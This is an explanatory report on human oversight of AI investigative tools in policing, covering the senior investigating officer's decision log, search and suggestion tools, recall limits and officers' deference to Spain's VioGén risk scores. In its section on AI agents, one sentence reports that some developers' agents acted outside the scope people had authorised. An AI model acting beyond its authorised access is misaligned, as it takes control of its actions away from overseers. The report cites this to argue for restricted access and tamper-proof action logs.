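# Human oversight of AI investigative tools in police and military-police work, and the changing role of the human lead

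## Who leads a criminal investigation, and which tasks AI systems now do

Police forces in several countries now use machine-learning software for part of the work of criminal investigation. This software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It searches the contents of seized phones, compares faces on CCTV with custody photographs, transcribes recorded speech and drafts reports. In police practice, one named officer, the human lead, still directs the investigation and is accountable for it. Human oversight here means whatever the human lead and the team do to instruct these AI tools, check their output and overrule it where it is wrong.

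### The human lead

In Britain, the human lead of a major or serious crime investigation is called the senior investigating officer (SIO). The College of Policing's official practice guide, *Managing effective investigations* (2013, last updated 2023), makes the SIO both lead investigator and manager. Most crimes are not assigned an SIO. The human lead is then a single investigator, who might handle a burglary or an assault, for example, alongside a caseload of others, with a supervisor and some specialist help.

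Suppose neighbours find a man dead at the foot of his stairs. The SIO begins with the explanations that fit: he fell, he fought with someone he knew, or he surprised a burglar. Each is a hypothesis, a provisional account the SIO expects to revise, and each suggests lines of enquiry, which are clues or directions worth pursuing. (American police call these "investigative leads", a term unrelated to the officer's title.) The man's phone may hold messages with an attacker he knew, and a street camera may show a burglar leaving. The SIO assigns one detective to the phone, another to the cameras and a third to the neighbours. The SIO then weighs what they bring back, abandons a hypothesis and sends them out again.

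The College of Policing expects this reassessment to continue for as long as new material arrives. It warns investigators against focusing too narrowly, overlooking available hypotheses, taking information at face value or leaving a statement unchallenged. Its *Investigation process*, a chart of the stages from first report to court, shows two formal evaluations where somebody has to decide what the material is worth, one before officers turn to managing a suspect and one before charge.

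The lead also relies on experts. The College's guide to running an investigation sets strict rules for consulting an outside expert. The investigator agrees terms of reference, supplies the necessary material, must not press for a particular answer, and should challenge an opinion that disregards relevant facts. The guide lists technology, such as CCTV and mobile data, separately, among physical resources like offices and vehicles. Software that searches 60,000 messages and picks out the forty that matter does work closer to an expert's. The College publishes separate guidance on data-driven technology, but the guide to running an investigation has no terms of reference for such software.

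If the case reaches trial, the lead may have to testify about why police arrested one person and stopped investigating another. Explaining such decisions is a large part of being responsible for an investigation. Saying that a detective recommended the decision is not much of an explanation, and saying that software recommended it seems no better.

The closest American equivalents to the SIO are the case detective in a city or county department and the case agent in a federal agency. A case detective typically does more of the interviewing and report writing in person than an SIO does, and commands fewer people. Federal case agents often work closely with a prosecutor well before any charge. American policing is also split among far more agencies. The National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (2026) puts the number of state and local agencies at nearly 18,000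 as of 2018, 93% of them with fewer than 100 sworn officers. A detective in such a small department may have nobody to assign to the camera footage, so a search tool may do work that would otherwise go undone, rather than replace a detective's reading as it might for an SIO.

Actual investigations often fall short of the good practice described above. Police Professional's *HMICFRS 'extremely disappointed' as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026) covers the first results of a new inspection programme in England and Wales. Inspectors rated none of the first 13 forces good at investigating crime; four were adequate, seven required improvement and two were inadequate. A fair comparison judges AI-assisted work against investigations like these, where officers are overloaded and miss basic steps, rather than against good practice.

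### The decision log

The SIO keeps a dated record of decisions and the reasons for them, which British police mostly call a policy file, though it is also known as a decision log. *The Recording of Investigative Policy Decisions and Maintenance of Investigative Policy Logs* (Surrey Police and Sussex Police, 2024) requires one for homicide, attempted murder, child rape, serious organised crime and several other categories, and for any case the SIO thinks needs one because of its complexity or likely scrutiny. The early entries cover the facts, the SIO's hypothesis, the offences under investigation, the team, the victims and suspects, and the first urgent actions. Later entries cover the lines of enquiry. The two forces treat the reasons for not pursuing a line as just as critical as the reasons for pursuing one, since there is no other record of an enquiry that nobody made.

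*SIO Defendable Decisions*, a short guide by Butler, a detective inspector in Cambridgeshire, says that an entry in a decision log must at least state the decision, who made it and why, with a time stamp that will survive scrutiny. Butler separates policy from action. "Examine the dead man's phone" is an action. The policy behind it might be that detectives will read only the last two weeks of messages, because the quarrel that witnesses describe began ten days before the death. The purpose of an entry, in Butler's phrase, is "putting a future person in your shoes", with only the information the SIO had at the time. He adds that chief officers should judge a risky decision by its quality and not by how things turned out, which they can do only if the reasoning is recorded. An AI-drafted log would be awkward for this purpose, because the rationale in it might never have been the lead's.

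That future person could be almost anyone with a stake in the case. The investigation team reads the log to learn what to do next. Reviewers also read it early. Police Scotland has senior colleagues examine a major investigation generally after 72 hours and ideally within seven days, and any reason for delay goes into the SIO's policy file. Surrey and Sussex expect SIOs to use the log when they answer questions from a victim's family, and expect outside scrutiny to draw on it too. Some people read the log a decade later. The Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan has published *Team 1 SIO (N50) Policy Decision 29* (2014), a page from a Royal Military Police log that gives the decision and the reason under separate headings. The entry is routine, and the officer who wrote it probably did not expect a public inquiry to read it. It records that the SIO wanted a forensic strategy compiled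 because the team now held more material than at the outset.

Prosecutors and defence lawyers may gain access to the log through disclosure, the duty to reveal to the defence material that may help it or weaken the prosecution. Fisher (2024), a barrister who reviewed the disclosure system for the government, wrote that errors in it can make cases collapse or cause a miscarriage of justice. Police must record, retain and review material, then reveal it to the prosecutor on schedules. Surrey and Sussex require officers to list every policy file on those schedules, with a separate one for sensitive matters such as covert tactics. The prosecutor decides what must be disclosed to the defence, so the SIO writes the log knowing that the defence might read it.

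The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC, 2025) gives the practical reason for a related document, the investigation management document, in which officers explain their enquiries to prosecutors. Cases had collapsed because police could not show that they had followed lines of enquiry pointing away from the suspect as well as towards them. Officers complained that the form was long and repetitive, and the Council has had a national group review it. The complaint deserves some sympathy, because recording reasons takes time, and AI tools are meant to save time.

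The log's usefulness depends on whether anyone could have altered it afterwards. Surrey and Sussex forbid any format that allows editing after the decision and prefer police systems that stamp and lock each entry. But Butler found no national standard for how SIOs capture policy, and lists Word documents and emails SIOs send to themselves among the methods in use. Surrey makes an exception for some covert packages, whose logs are Word files that officers print, sign and upload as PDFs.

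### What the tools do

Investigative AI tools fall into five rough groups by task. They differ considerably in how much of the lead's own work they do.

Search and triage tools search and rank seized or recorded material so that detectives look first at what seems most likely to matter. Longeye, an American start-up, was testing one with 12 agencies in January 2026, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing*. In the pilot, detectives in Akron, Ohio, use it to search jail phone calls, interviews and police footage for passages such as confessions. Longeye's chief executive, Guillaume Delepine, told Axios that about 70% of investigators lack the time to review all the digital evidence they collect, but the article cites no survey to support his figure. He also said that his company tells agencies "don't bring the chatbot to court" and advises them to bring the moment in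 the recording that it found. This keeps the evidence in a form that people can examine themselves, but it doesn't address the hours of recording that the software ranked low and nobody played.

Identification tools work on faces, vehicles and voices. The most common form in Britain is retrospective facial recognition, which is used after the event. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, police take an image from CCTV, a phone or social media, and the system compares it with the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, and lists the most similar faces. An operator then verifies any match and passes it to the investigating officers. Cheshire Constabulary uses the method routinely. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* records that the force tried it on historical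 cases in 2022, built an application into its crime management system in 2024 so that officers could submit images from mobile devices, and now counts the practice as implemented. A newer variant, in which an officer photographs someone in the street and searches at once, is at an earlier stage. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* reports a Merseyside pilot on 125 officers' phones. Number-plate recognition is old enough that the College lists it among ordinary resources. Voice comparison has a lower profile, and the Home Office does not include it in its examples of AI identification.

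The Australian Federal Police use AI for transcription, translation and object recognition, and make limited use of a large language model, according to the force's October 2026 statement as summarised in APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* (2026). The tracker follows Australian agencies' public statements on AI and uses a language model to summarise them. A person must review outputs before anyone uses them. The force withholds detailed use cases to protect sensitive capabilities, so outsiders cannot tell how often that review changes anything.

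Summary tools condense a case file, while link analysis maps connections between people, phones, vehicles and places across many files. The British government has funded trials of case-file summaries since 2024, but the more ambitious work of joining data is still in development. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reported in July that tools being developed with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, will let investigators use AI on mobile phone data and share intelligence between forces. In the United States, the software company Mark43 has put a summary product, BriefAI, on general sale after a pilot with agencies including the Louisville police. The only source for its performance is the vendor's press release. BriefAI also lists outstanding actions and next steps, so its summaries include suggestions about what to do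 next, a decision central to the human lead's job.

Drafting tools write the first version of a document. San Francisco police were piloting one such tool, Axon's Draft One, in January 2026, Axios reported. The department limits the pilot to citations and lower-level cases.

In practice, the output from one group of tasks is used in the next. AI tools search a transcript, summarise the search results, and write a draft from the summary. An SIO could read a fluent two-page account of the last fortnight of the man on the stairs even though no one on the team had opened the messages. If the software transcribed a name wrongly on the first day, the account would repeat the error.

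### How widely police use them

There is no public count of which British forces use which tools. The best figures are for facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarises an inspection that the Home Secretary commissioned in November 2025 from HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. British law enforcement bodies now make more than 300,000 retrospective search requests a year, up from around 250,000 in 2024. Two forces made over 25,000 requests each between April 2025 and March 2026, while several made fewer than a thousand. Differences in force size explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* describes governance that is just as uneven, with some forces having established policies and others relying heavily on limited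 national guidance.

The inspectors also found that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance. Trained officers have been able to search the national database since 2013, but the forces had not collected the information needed to tell whether the searches helped. Live facial recognition, which scans passers-by against a watchlist, is less widespread. POST counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using it in March 2026.

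American figures are less reliable. The National Policing Institute polled 217 law enforcement attendees at a conference of the body that accredits police agencies. Thirty-eight per cent said they were using AI, 32% were piloting or evaluating it and 20% were not using it. People who attend an accreditation conference are not a random sample, and some may work for the same department. The Institute concluded that most agencies are just starting and moving cautiously, and the poll doesn't seem to support a stronger claim.

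Official figures can also miss what officers do on their own initiative. ITPro's *ICO reprimands Metropolitan Police over use of shadow IT* reports that London officers and staff created around 500 accounts on Auror, a retail-crime platform with facial recognition and other AI features, between March 2023 and September 2024. They actively used about 375 of the accounts in policing. The force had never formally approved the platform, so a register that relies on forces to declare their tools would not have included it.

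### PoliceAI

The government announced the National Centre for AI in Policing, or PoliceAI, for England and Wales in its January 2026 Police Reform White Paper, which also proposes a single National Police Service. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026) reports the government's view that AI use differs markedly between the 43 forces because each has made its own choices and investments. PoliceAI began assembling staff in April and launched on 10 June. The College of Policing hosts it until the National Police Service exists.

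Accounts of the national AI policing centre's budget differ because some confuse it with a larger package. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, put the budget at £115 million in *New national AI policing centre set to help forces benefit from technology*. That is the White Paper's wider package for AI and automation. The centre itself gets £75 million over three years, according to the government's launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) says the wider package also pays for software that redacts video and audio, automation of routine data entry, help with non-emergency calls and 40 more live facial recognition units. A further £26 million for a national facial recognition system brings the total to £141 million, which the launch announcement rounds down to £140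 million.

The centre's laboratory will test commercial and open-source models on British policing tasks, adapt them and publish guidance on using them. Its first-year plans include assistants for case files and disclosure, rapid analysis of CCTV and other digital media, image classification, and pilots of transcription and translation. Up to 10 forces will run large trials in 2026–27 of tools for triaging, disclosing and summarising digital evidence. The government plans to extend these tools to every force in 2027. Because it set that date before the trials could produce results, it has left little room to change the plan if the results are disappointing.

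The launch announcement describes a case from earlier trials in which software reviewed 800 hours of footage from a kidnapping in three hours, and an early guilty plea followed. A detective watching at normal speed for eight hours a day would need 100 days. The announcement contains no figure for what the software missed, and the guilty plea meant no court examined the question.

PoliceAI will also publish a registry of the tools forces use, with the purpose, risks and safeguards of each. The government promised a first version by autumn 2026 and expects every chief constable to complete it. But it also expects the entries to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, so some tools may not be made public.

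The Home Office has also decided that the centre will not run models for day-to-day operations, rule on whether a tool is ethical to use, or make operational decisions based on a model's output. Those last two responsibilities stay with chief officers, who decide when and how their forces use AI. The factsheet does not mention the SIO, who will have to deal with the output and write the log.

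## How investigators give AI systems work, and what comes back

Investigators load material into a search tool and type a question. They get back a ranked list of passages, a written answer, or both. Longeye, the start-up whose tool detectives in Akron were piloting in January 2026, is a convenient example because several of its police users have talked to reporters. The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner*, which draws on Washington Post interviews, reports that 35 American agencies are in the early stages of adopting the tool, compared with the 12 that were testing it in January. Most descriptions of how it works come from the company, while the police mostly describe the time it saves them.

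### One search, step by step

Suppose the SIO in the case of the man on the stairs wants to know whether anyone had threatened him, and a suspect's phone holds 100,000 messages. Police first need legal authority to search them. In the United States that generally means a warrant, which a detective drafts and a judge grants or refuses. In Government Technology's *Can a New AI-Powered Platform Help Police Close Cases?*, Longeye's chief executive, Delépine, describes the courts' approval of warrants as "where we go to eliminate bias". But the judge decides whether police may search the data, and usually has little say in what they later ask about it.

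Amy Kimpel, a law professor who directs an innocence clinic in San Diego, argues in the same article that people's last privacy protection was the impracticality of reading everything, and that this software removes it. A detective with a warrant for a whole phone might once have read a few thousand of its 100,000 messages, but can now search them all. The SIO can restore a limit, for instance by having the team load only the last two weeks of data. But loading the whole phone is easier, and then the limit holds only if nobody asks a wider question.

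*Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) relays a WIRED investigation of a product from Flock, an American maker of number-plate cameras. Police can use the product to look for people by how they travel, without starting from a plate, name or crime. Longeye's makers, by contrast, designed it largely for material that police already hold under a warrant, which at least ties the search to an investigation.

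The detective or an analyst then chooses what to upload. Longeye accepts phone data, jail calls, emails, handwritten notes, images, spreadsheets and location records. Police Chief Magazine's *Empowering the Modern Investigator*, a product feature based on an interview with Delépine, mentions one case with 12,000 jail calls and the records of three Instagram accounts. The company says that each case file is closed, so the analysis draws only on what police uploaded. It also says, in its launch release on Business Wire, that its models never train on case data. A closed file should keep internet rumours out of a summary, but the analysis can't include a second phone that nobody uploaded or a folder that nobody could decrypt. The
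 answer "no threats found" looks the same whether or not the threats were in the upload. With a list of what the team loaded, held back and failed to open, the SIO could tell the difference.

Next the software indexes the upload to make it searchable. Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* (2026) describes how Longeye and a rival, Closure, transcribe audio, translate it, label images and put everything in one searchable collection. Such tools typically also split long documents into short passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for threats can then find "you'll be sorry", even though it contains no threatening word. The vendor makes nearly all the decisions at this stage, and the detective may not know about them. Transcription may drop the word "not" or misspell a nickname.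 A split in the wrong place can separate a threat from the next message, which shows that it was a joke.

Translation makes such errors harder to catch. Longeye advertises one-click translation of 100 languages. In Oklahoma City, a sex crimes investigator used it to translate ten of a suspect's phone calls into English and found a confession. A child rape case that was heading for trial became a likely plea agreement. But an investigator who needs the translation presumably can't check it against the recording, so someone who speaks the language has to listen before police rely on the translation.

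The investigator has most control over the question put to the software. "Find threats against him" comes from the hypothesis that somebody killed the man, and "Had he been dizzy, or drinking?" from the hypothesis that he fell. The two questions will produce different lists from the same messages. Kimpel worries that investigators prompt the software for incriminating material and never ask for anything that might help the suspect. An SIO can partly address this by requiring at least one question for each live hypothesis, including the accident, and keeping the exact wording. Longeye's entry in a directory of the FBI National Academy's alumni association, FBINAA's *Longeye*, advertises "no training required". That may well be true of operating the software, but choosing questions is detective work, and the College of Policing's rules for consulting an outside expert would suit a typed prompt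 quite well.

At the retrieval step, the software scores every passage against the question and shows the investigator the highest-scoring ones. Someone, often the vendor, sets the minimum score a passage needs to appear. The investigator can judge only the passages that meet it.

Finally, a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, writes an answer from the retrieved passages. Longeye attaches a citation to each piece of analysis, and clicking on a sentence in a summary opens the line of the transcript or document that supports it. Delépine calls this "verification-first design" and admits that the AI will make mistakes. In one example he gives, Longeye flagged a call as a confession when the suspect's priest was reading aloud, in Spanish, a biblical passage about confessing sins. Investigators listened to the 15 seconds, recognised the Bible and moved on. Limiting the software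 to the case file did not prevent the error, because the software misread something that was in the file. Kimpel asked how many investigators would have moved on if the error had been less obvious.

A link shows the investigator where a sentence came from, but somebody still has to read the messages on either side of the passage to judge whether the sentence is a fair account of it. If the link opens a transcript, that is also machine output, and somebody has to play the recording to complete the check. A claim that there were no threats after a certain date has no passage to link to.

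How much checking an answer needs depends on the kind of question. In one of Delépine's stories, police in San Mateo County, California, had about 300,000 phone-mast records from two robberies an hour's drive apart. Longeye picked out the seven phones that appeared at both. Four belonged to telemarketing companies, and the other three communicated only with one another. An analyst with a spreadsheet could repeat that search and should get the same seven phones. In another of his stories, from the same county, the software went through 537 jail calls in a homicide case and flagged one exchange in which a speaker seems to admit shooting a woman. Anyone can listen to that exchange and judge it, but somebody would have to listen to the other 536 calls to learn whether they held anything important, such as a different person's admission.

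### What stays unseen

Recall is the share of relevant items that a search finds, and precision is the share of found items that are relevant. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 messages on the phone are relevant, and the tool has 90% recall and 50% precision. These numbers are invented, and neither Delépine nor the detectives quoted about Longeye give real ones. The tool finds 180 of the 200 relevant messages, but it shows 360 messages in all because only half of what it shows is relevant.

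| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to the detective | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| Not shown | 20 | 99,620 | 99,640 |
| Whole phone | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

A detective who carefully reads the 360 messages the tool returned will correct its poor precision by throwing out the 180 irrelevant ones. The result will look thorough, but it will still lack the 20 relevant messages the tool didn't show, because checking the output doesn't improve recall.

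The SIO can check for missed messages by having somebody read a random sample of the unflagged ones, but the sample has to be large. Suppose somebody reads 3,000 of them, more than eight times as many as the tool flagged. On average the sample will contain 3,000 × 20 ÷ 99,640, or about 0.6, relevant messages. There is about a 54% chance that it will contain none, even though there are 20 relevant messages among those the tool didn't flag. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, somebody would have to read nearly 14,000.

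A clean sample also supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Even if a sample of 3,000 contains nothing relevant, there could still be up to about 100 relevant messages among the rest, at the usual 95% confidence level. With that many missed, the tool's recall would be closer to 65% than 90%. The SIO could honestly write in the log that the tool had probably not missed hundreds of messages, but could not claim it had missed none.

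The missed messages are unlikely to be a random selection either. Software tends to miss what it handles poorly, such as voice notes, slang, photographs of handwriting and some languages. If one of the people in the case communicates that way, most of the 20 could be theirs, and one of those messages could clear the suspect. An SIO may learn more from simple tests aimed at this weakness than from a random sample. The team can check whether the tool finds relevant messages that detectives already know about, reword the question, or read everything from the night of the death regardless of what the tool flagged.

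The tool is still worth using. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 35 eight-hour days to read the whole phone, and would also get bored and miss things. Reading the 360 takes an hour. If the team would otherwise have skimmed a few hundred messages and stopped, finding 180 of the 200 is much better. The danger is that the SIO treats reading the 360 as equal to reading the whole phone, and closes a line of enquiry because the search found nothing.

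### Evidence from users

Lauren Cunningham, an Oklahoma City detective, was sceptical when her department asked her to test Longeye. She told The Washington Post that monitoring murder suspects' jail calls used to take her about 20 hours a week and now takes fewer than five. A colleague found patterns in thousands of pages of financial documents in a fraction of the usual time. The police chief in Redmond, Washington, has said detectives searched 60 hours of jail calls in minutes to confirm key evidence in a cold case, but GeekWire reports that he sees such tools as only part of the solution.

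The Oklahoma prison system is also testing Longeye. The prison system monitors nearly 50 million minutes of prisoners' calls a year, enough to occupy more than 400 people listening full time, and has data from 6,700 confiscated phones. Its chief of operations said that analysis of one phone exposed a planned assault, which officers then prevented, and that without Longeye the plan "would have gone unnoticed". He is probably right, since nobody was likely to search that phone otherwise.

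In another trial, police in El Cajon, California, who have 30 people in their investigative unit, had used Longeye on only one case as the trial neared its end. A lieutenant blamed competing priorities, not the product. El Cajon had not committed to a full deployment, and neither had the San Diego County Sheriff's Office, which called Longeye one of the more impressive products it had seen recently. Government Technology reports that the decision depends on money for both agencies. The price is based on the number of officers, and an agency with 20 would pay $5,000 a year.

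The company's own figures are larger and harder to interpret. Delépine says that in a few months of 2026 Longeye processed 25 million files and did about 34 years' worth of detective work. Spread over 35 agencies, that is roughly one year of one detective's work per agency. Police Chief Magazine reports that an investigator processed 853 hours of jail calls and 50,000 pages of social media in an hour, but the software did the processing. If it flagged just 1% of the audio, the investigator still had more than eight hours of calls to listen to.

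Users mostly report saving time, along with a few memorable finds. These are real benefits, and Cunningham has no obvious reason to exaggerate hers. But users notice what a tool finds more easily than what it misses, so their stories will tend to make any search tool look good. Most cases in which police used Longeye have also not yet reached a verdict or a plea, and defence lawyers have had little chance to look for what it missed.

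British evidence has a similar gap. The College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* (2026) sets out a project, run with the consultancy Crest Advisory, to study the tools in a small group of forces. The College notes that forces are quickly adopting different products and that most of their internal evaluations suggest productivity gains, but it wants more robust evidence. The project will compare what the tools can do, what they cost to introduce and run, how much time they save and how they affect operational outcomes. It will also collect lessons from putting them into use and produce standard measures so that later studies can compare products.

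The project therefore largely prepares for a future study of impact. It began in January 2026 and was due to finish in April. In early June the College's project page still listed the forces as undecided and had no results. Recall isn't among the measures the College names, although a comparison of capability could include it. Measuring recall would be laborious but not difficult in principle. Researchers would take closed cases in which detectives had read everything, run each tool on the same material, and count what it missed. PoliceAI's trials of digital evidence tools would be a good place to do this, before every force gets the tools.

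### Tools that propose the next step

Investigators decide what to ask a search tool, but some newer products suggest what to do next. Closure, which police in Anchorage, Alaska, have bought on a five-year, $375,000 contract, can offer detectives alternative theories and suspects after processing the evidence. Its chief executive, Aaron Zelinger, told Axios that the company doesn't want AI "automating law enforcement decisions", and compares the software to Watsons assisting Sherlock Holmes.

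Producing hypotheses, including alternative suspects, is among the human lead's main jobs. If the team has decided that the crime arose from a quarrel and the software suggests a burglar, that might be an easy way to guard against the narrow focus the College of Policing warns about. Much depends on timing. Anchorage's police chief says the process helps detectives "tighten up loose ends" before trial, but by then the team has charged somebody and has a motive to treat the burglar theory as an argument to rebut. An SIO who wanted a real alternative would ask for it in the first week.

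Police in Maharashtra, the Indian state that includes Mumbai, routinely use a tool that proposes investigative steps. *A race against time* (Lim, 2025), an article on Microsoft's news site, describes the tool, MahaCrimeOS AI. The software company CyberEye built it on Microsoft's AI services with MARVEL, a company the state government owns. Officers in Nagpur district have used it since April 2025, mainly to investigate online fraud. The account comes from a vendor, though it includes named officers and one victim.

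A bank clerk lost more than three million rupees (about $34,000) to a fake share-trading app. She brought phone numbers, screenshots and bank statements to a police station, where registering her complaint took 15 minutes. The software extracts details from such documents, typed or handwritten, in English, Hindi or Marathi, and enters them in the right sections of a case file. An AI assistant then analyses the case, suggests ways to pursue it and generates a workflow. It drafts letters asking banks to freeze accounts and asking telephone companies for call records. When the records arrive, the officer can ask the assistant how to proceed, or click on its suggestions to analyse them or search public sources for a phone number.

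The money had passed through 40 to 50 banks. Ashish Singh Thakur, the officer on the case, said gathering the information took about a week, when it would once have taken two to three months. He now handles seven or eight cases a month, up from one. Some of that improvement may have little to do with AI. CyberEye's founder said police previously had no standard legal notice for requesting information from banks, and a good template alone would have saved time. Police have so far recovered about 800,000 rupees, roughly a quarter of what the clerk lost.

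Suggested steps seem reasonable for this kind of crime. The right first moves in an online fraud are well known, speed matters because the money is moving, and the developers built the state police's own investigation protocols into the software. The investigator's experience also matters. Harssh Poddar, who heads both the Nagpur Rural police and MARVEL and so has a stake in the product, said some investigators used to almost freeze when they got a cybercrime case, and waited for detailed instructions from senior colleagues. He believes the software has made them more confident and better at making decisions.

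The software plausibly makes officers more confident, but it is harder to show that it improves their decisions, because an officer who couldn't have planned the investigation alone will have trouble noticing what the software's plan leaves out. When a senior colleague gave the instructions, the two also talked, and either might have noticed that the case was unusual. If the software gives the instructions instead, supervisors will need another occasion for that conversation. They could perhaps ask officers which suggestions they rejected and why, since an officer who never rejects any is probably doing little to direct the investigation.

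The state announced in December 2025 that it would extend MahaCrimeOS AI from 23 police stations to all 1,100. Microsoft's *Safeguarding Society with Visionary AI Leadership* puts the pilot at 25 stations and describes the extension as planned. Neither account reports a completed rollout. The Microsoft account also says that the system "profiles persons of interest", a much more delicate task than drafting letters to banks, but doesn't explain how officers check the profiles.

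Maharashtra is developing related systems. Hindustan Times' *Beed police launch AI-powered ‘DeepEye’ pilot project* describes one that suggests which offences a complaint might support and identifies repeat offenders. Such suggestions tend to point towards people police already know, since a first-time offender has no record to match. DeepEye also gives senior officers a dashboard that tracks delays and highlights top-performing officers. Investigators who know their delays are being tracked have a reason to accept the system's suggestion and move on.

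Another system, Tapas Sarathi, would cover an investigation from the first report to the charge sheet, point out gaps in the evidence and use past judgments to help officers understand how courts assessed evidence. Rediff's *How Technology Is Transforming Maharashtra Policing* (2026) reports that two pilots are in development and that the government will adopt the more effective one. The chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, told police at the same event that technology must not make them complacent or cut them off from the field, because "there are things that technology cannot tell us".

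### AI agents

In Lim's account of MahaCrimeOS AI, an officer starts each step with a question or a click. An AI agent, by contrast, chooses and carries out several steps by itself towards a goal somebody gave it. Poddar has called the Maharashtra models "agentic", but vendors use the word loosely. A useful test is whether anything happens in the investigation before a person approves it.

A product from the American company Truleo seems to pass that test. According to a company release on Police1, a police department issues a telephone number for the area around a crime, and residents call or text it to report what they saw. The AI conducts the interview, filters the answers and highlights those most likely to advance the investigation. In the staircase case, it would replace the detective the SIO sent to talk to the neighbours.

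Truleo says the AI is unaffected by fatigue or unconscious bias, and that people who are reluctant to open the door to police may prefer it. The second claim is plausible, but a witness gives a first account only once, and the agent has chosen the follow-up questions before any detective knows the conversation took place. The filter that ranks the calls has the same weakness as a search. A neighbour who mentions that the man had seemed unsteady for weeks hasn't described an attacker, so the software could easily rank that call near the bottom, although it may be the best evidence that he fell. An SIO who used such a tool would want somebody to go through all the calls, and most streets would produce few enough to make that practical.

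US federal and military law enforcement bodies are cautious about AI in general, according to AFCEA's *AI Brings Speed to Law Enforcement*. Agents give them more reason for caution, because an agent needs permission to act as well as to read. AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that some of their agents had acted outside the scope people had authorised. A police force therefore shouldn't rely on telling an agent to stay within one case. It should give the agent an account that can open only the material the warrant covers, and keep a record of its actions that the agent can't alter.

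## Why officers defer to AI outputs, and how well they catch errors

When an AI tool makes a mistake in an investigation, police mostly rely on a person to notice it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or against contrary evidence, makes people less likely to notice. Researchers have documented it extensively in aviation and medicine. People also show selective adherence, which means they follow an output when it fits what they already believe and disregard it when it doesn't.

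Suppose software compares a face from the street camera near the dead man's house with custody photographs, and ranks a known burglar first. An SIO with automation bias sends officers to arrest him even though a neighbour described a much taller man. An SIO who already suspected a burglar makes the same arrest because the match supports that theory, but would have questioned the software if it had ranked the dead man's brother first. Telling both SIOs to trust their own judgement would help the first but make the second more biased. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) calls the aim appropriate reliance, which means neither stubbornly rejecting an AI system's recommendations nor complacently accepting them.

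### Spain's 95% figure

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will do it again. The officer who takes the woman's complaint marks risk indicators, such as death threats or extreme jealousy, as present or absent. The software converts the answers into a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) examined a version with 35 indicators and five levels. That version added up weighted answers without machine learning, so it was much simpler than the search tools described earlier. But police had carried out more than three million VioGén assessments by 2019, which makes it a far larger test of how officers treat a computer's recommendation than any experiment.

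Officers using Spain's VioGén software kept its risk level in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. This figure is historical because it predates both the form that Eticas examined and VioGén-2, which Spain introduced in October 2024. The Ministry of Territorial Policy announced new procedures from July 2025 in *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). VioGén now has four risk levels, each with compulsory protection measures, according to the Interior Ministry's *Estadísticas del Sistema VioGén* (2026).

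Eticas takes the figure as a sign that officers were letting the system decide. There is good reason to suspect this, because raising a woman's risk from low to high brought her next review forward from 60 days to seven and committed the force to more protection in the meantime. The designers had set the thresholds between levels partly to match police resources, so an officer who often raised the level would soon have been asking for protection the force could not supply. Keeping the level required no extra work at the time, and if the man attacked again, the officer could point to the score. Eticas also cites research by Estévez Mendoza suggesting that officers relied on the system more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload.

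Officers also had little chance to learn from the worst errors. The psychologist in charge of VioGén told AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) that about one woman in 10,000 is killed after reporting. An officer who took 100 complaints a year would see about one such killing in a century, and might reasonably conclude that low scores are safe. Other violence is much more common. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) relays Interior Ministry figures that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. Officers could learn from these cases if they were told when a woman whose score they had accepted reported further harm.

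In 2022, police in Madrid accepted a software program's low-risk score for Lobna Hemid and sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, concluded that it is hard to tell where the software's recommendations end and human decisions begin.

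Even so, an agreement rate of 95% doesn't prove deference. Officers may have kept most scores because they had independently reached the same view. The rules also let them raise a score but not lower it, so an officer who thought a score was too high had to keep it and was counted as agreeing. And because officers filled in the form themselves, one who was convinced that a woman was in danger could mark every doubtful item as "present" and get a high score without overriding anything.

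The rate also doesn't show which scores officers changed. Suppose the software seriously underestimates the risk in 50 cases out of 1,000. Officers would catch every error if they raised the score in exactly those 50 cases, but only two or three on average if they raised it in 50 cases chosen at random. The agreement rate would be 95% either way. The rate also describes cases rather than individual officers, although Eticas writes at one point that 95% of officers left the score alone. A few officers might have made all the changes.

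How bad it was for officers to keep the score depends on how accurate the score was. AlgorithmWatch reports that a study by VioGén's own team put the score's area under the curve between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the man attacked again had a higher score than one in which he didn't, and a coin toss would get 0.5. The score was useful, but it left many errors for officers to correct.

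Its record on killings is harder to interpret. Of 15 women killed in 2014 who had previously reported the man, 14 had a low or unspecified risk level. Around 94% of active cases were at the two lowest levels in 2015, so this is about what one would expect if the killings were spread evenly across all cases. Either the score gave police almost no indication of who would be killed, or the protection given to women at higher levels worked. Madrid's regional government has since asked for a review of VioGén-2's protocols, pointing out that three of the last four women killed in the region had low-risk ratings, but that figure is ambiguous in the same way.

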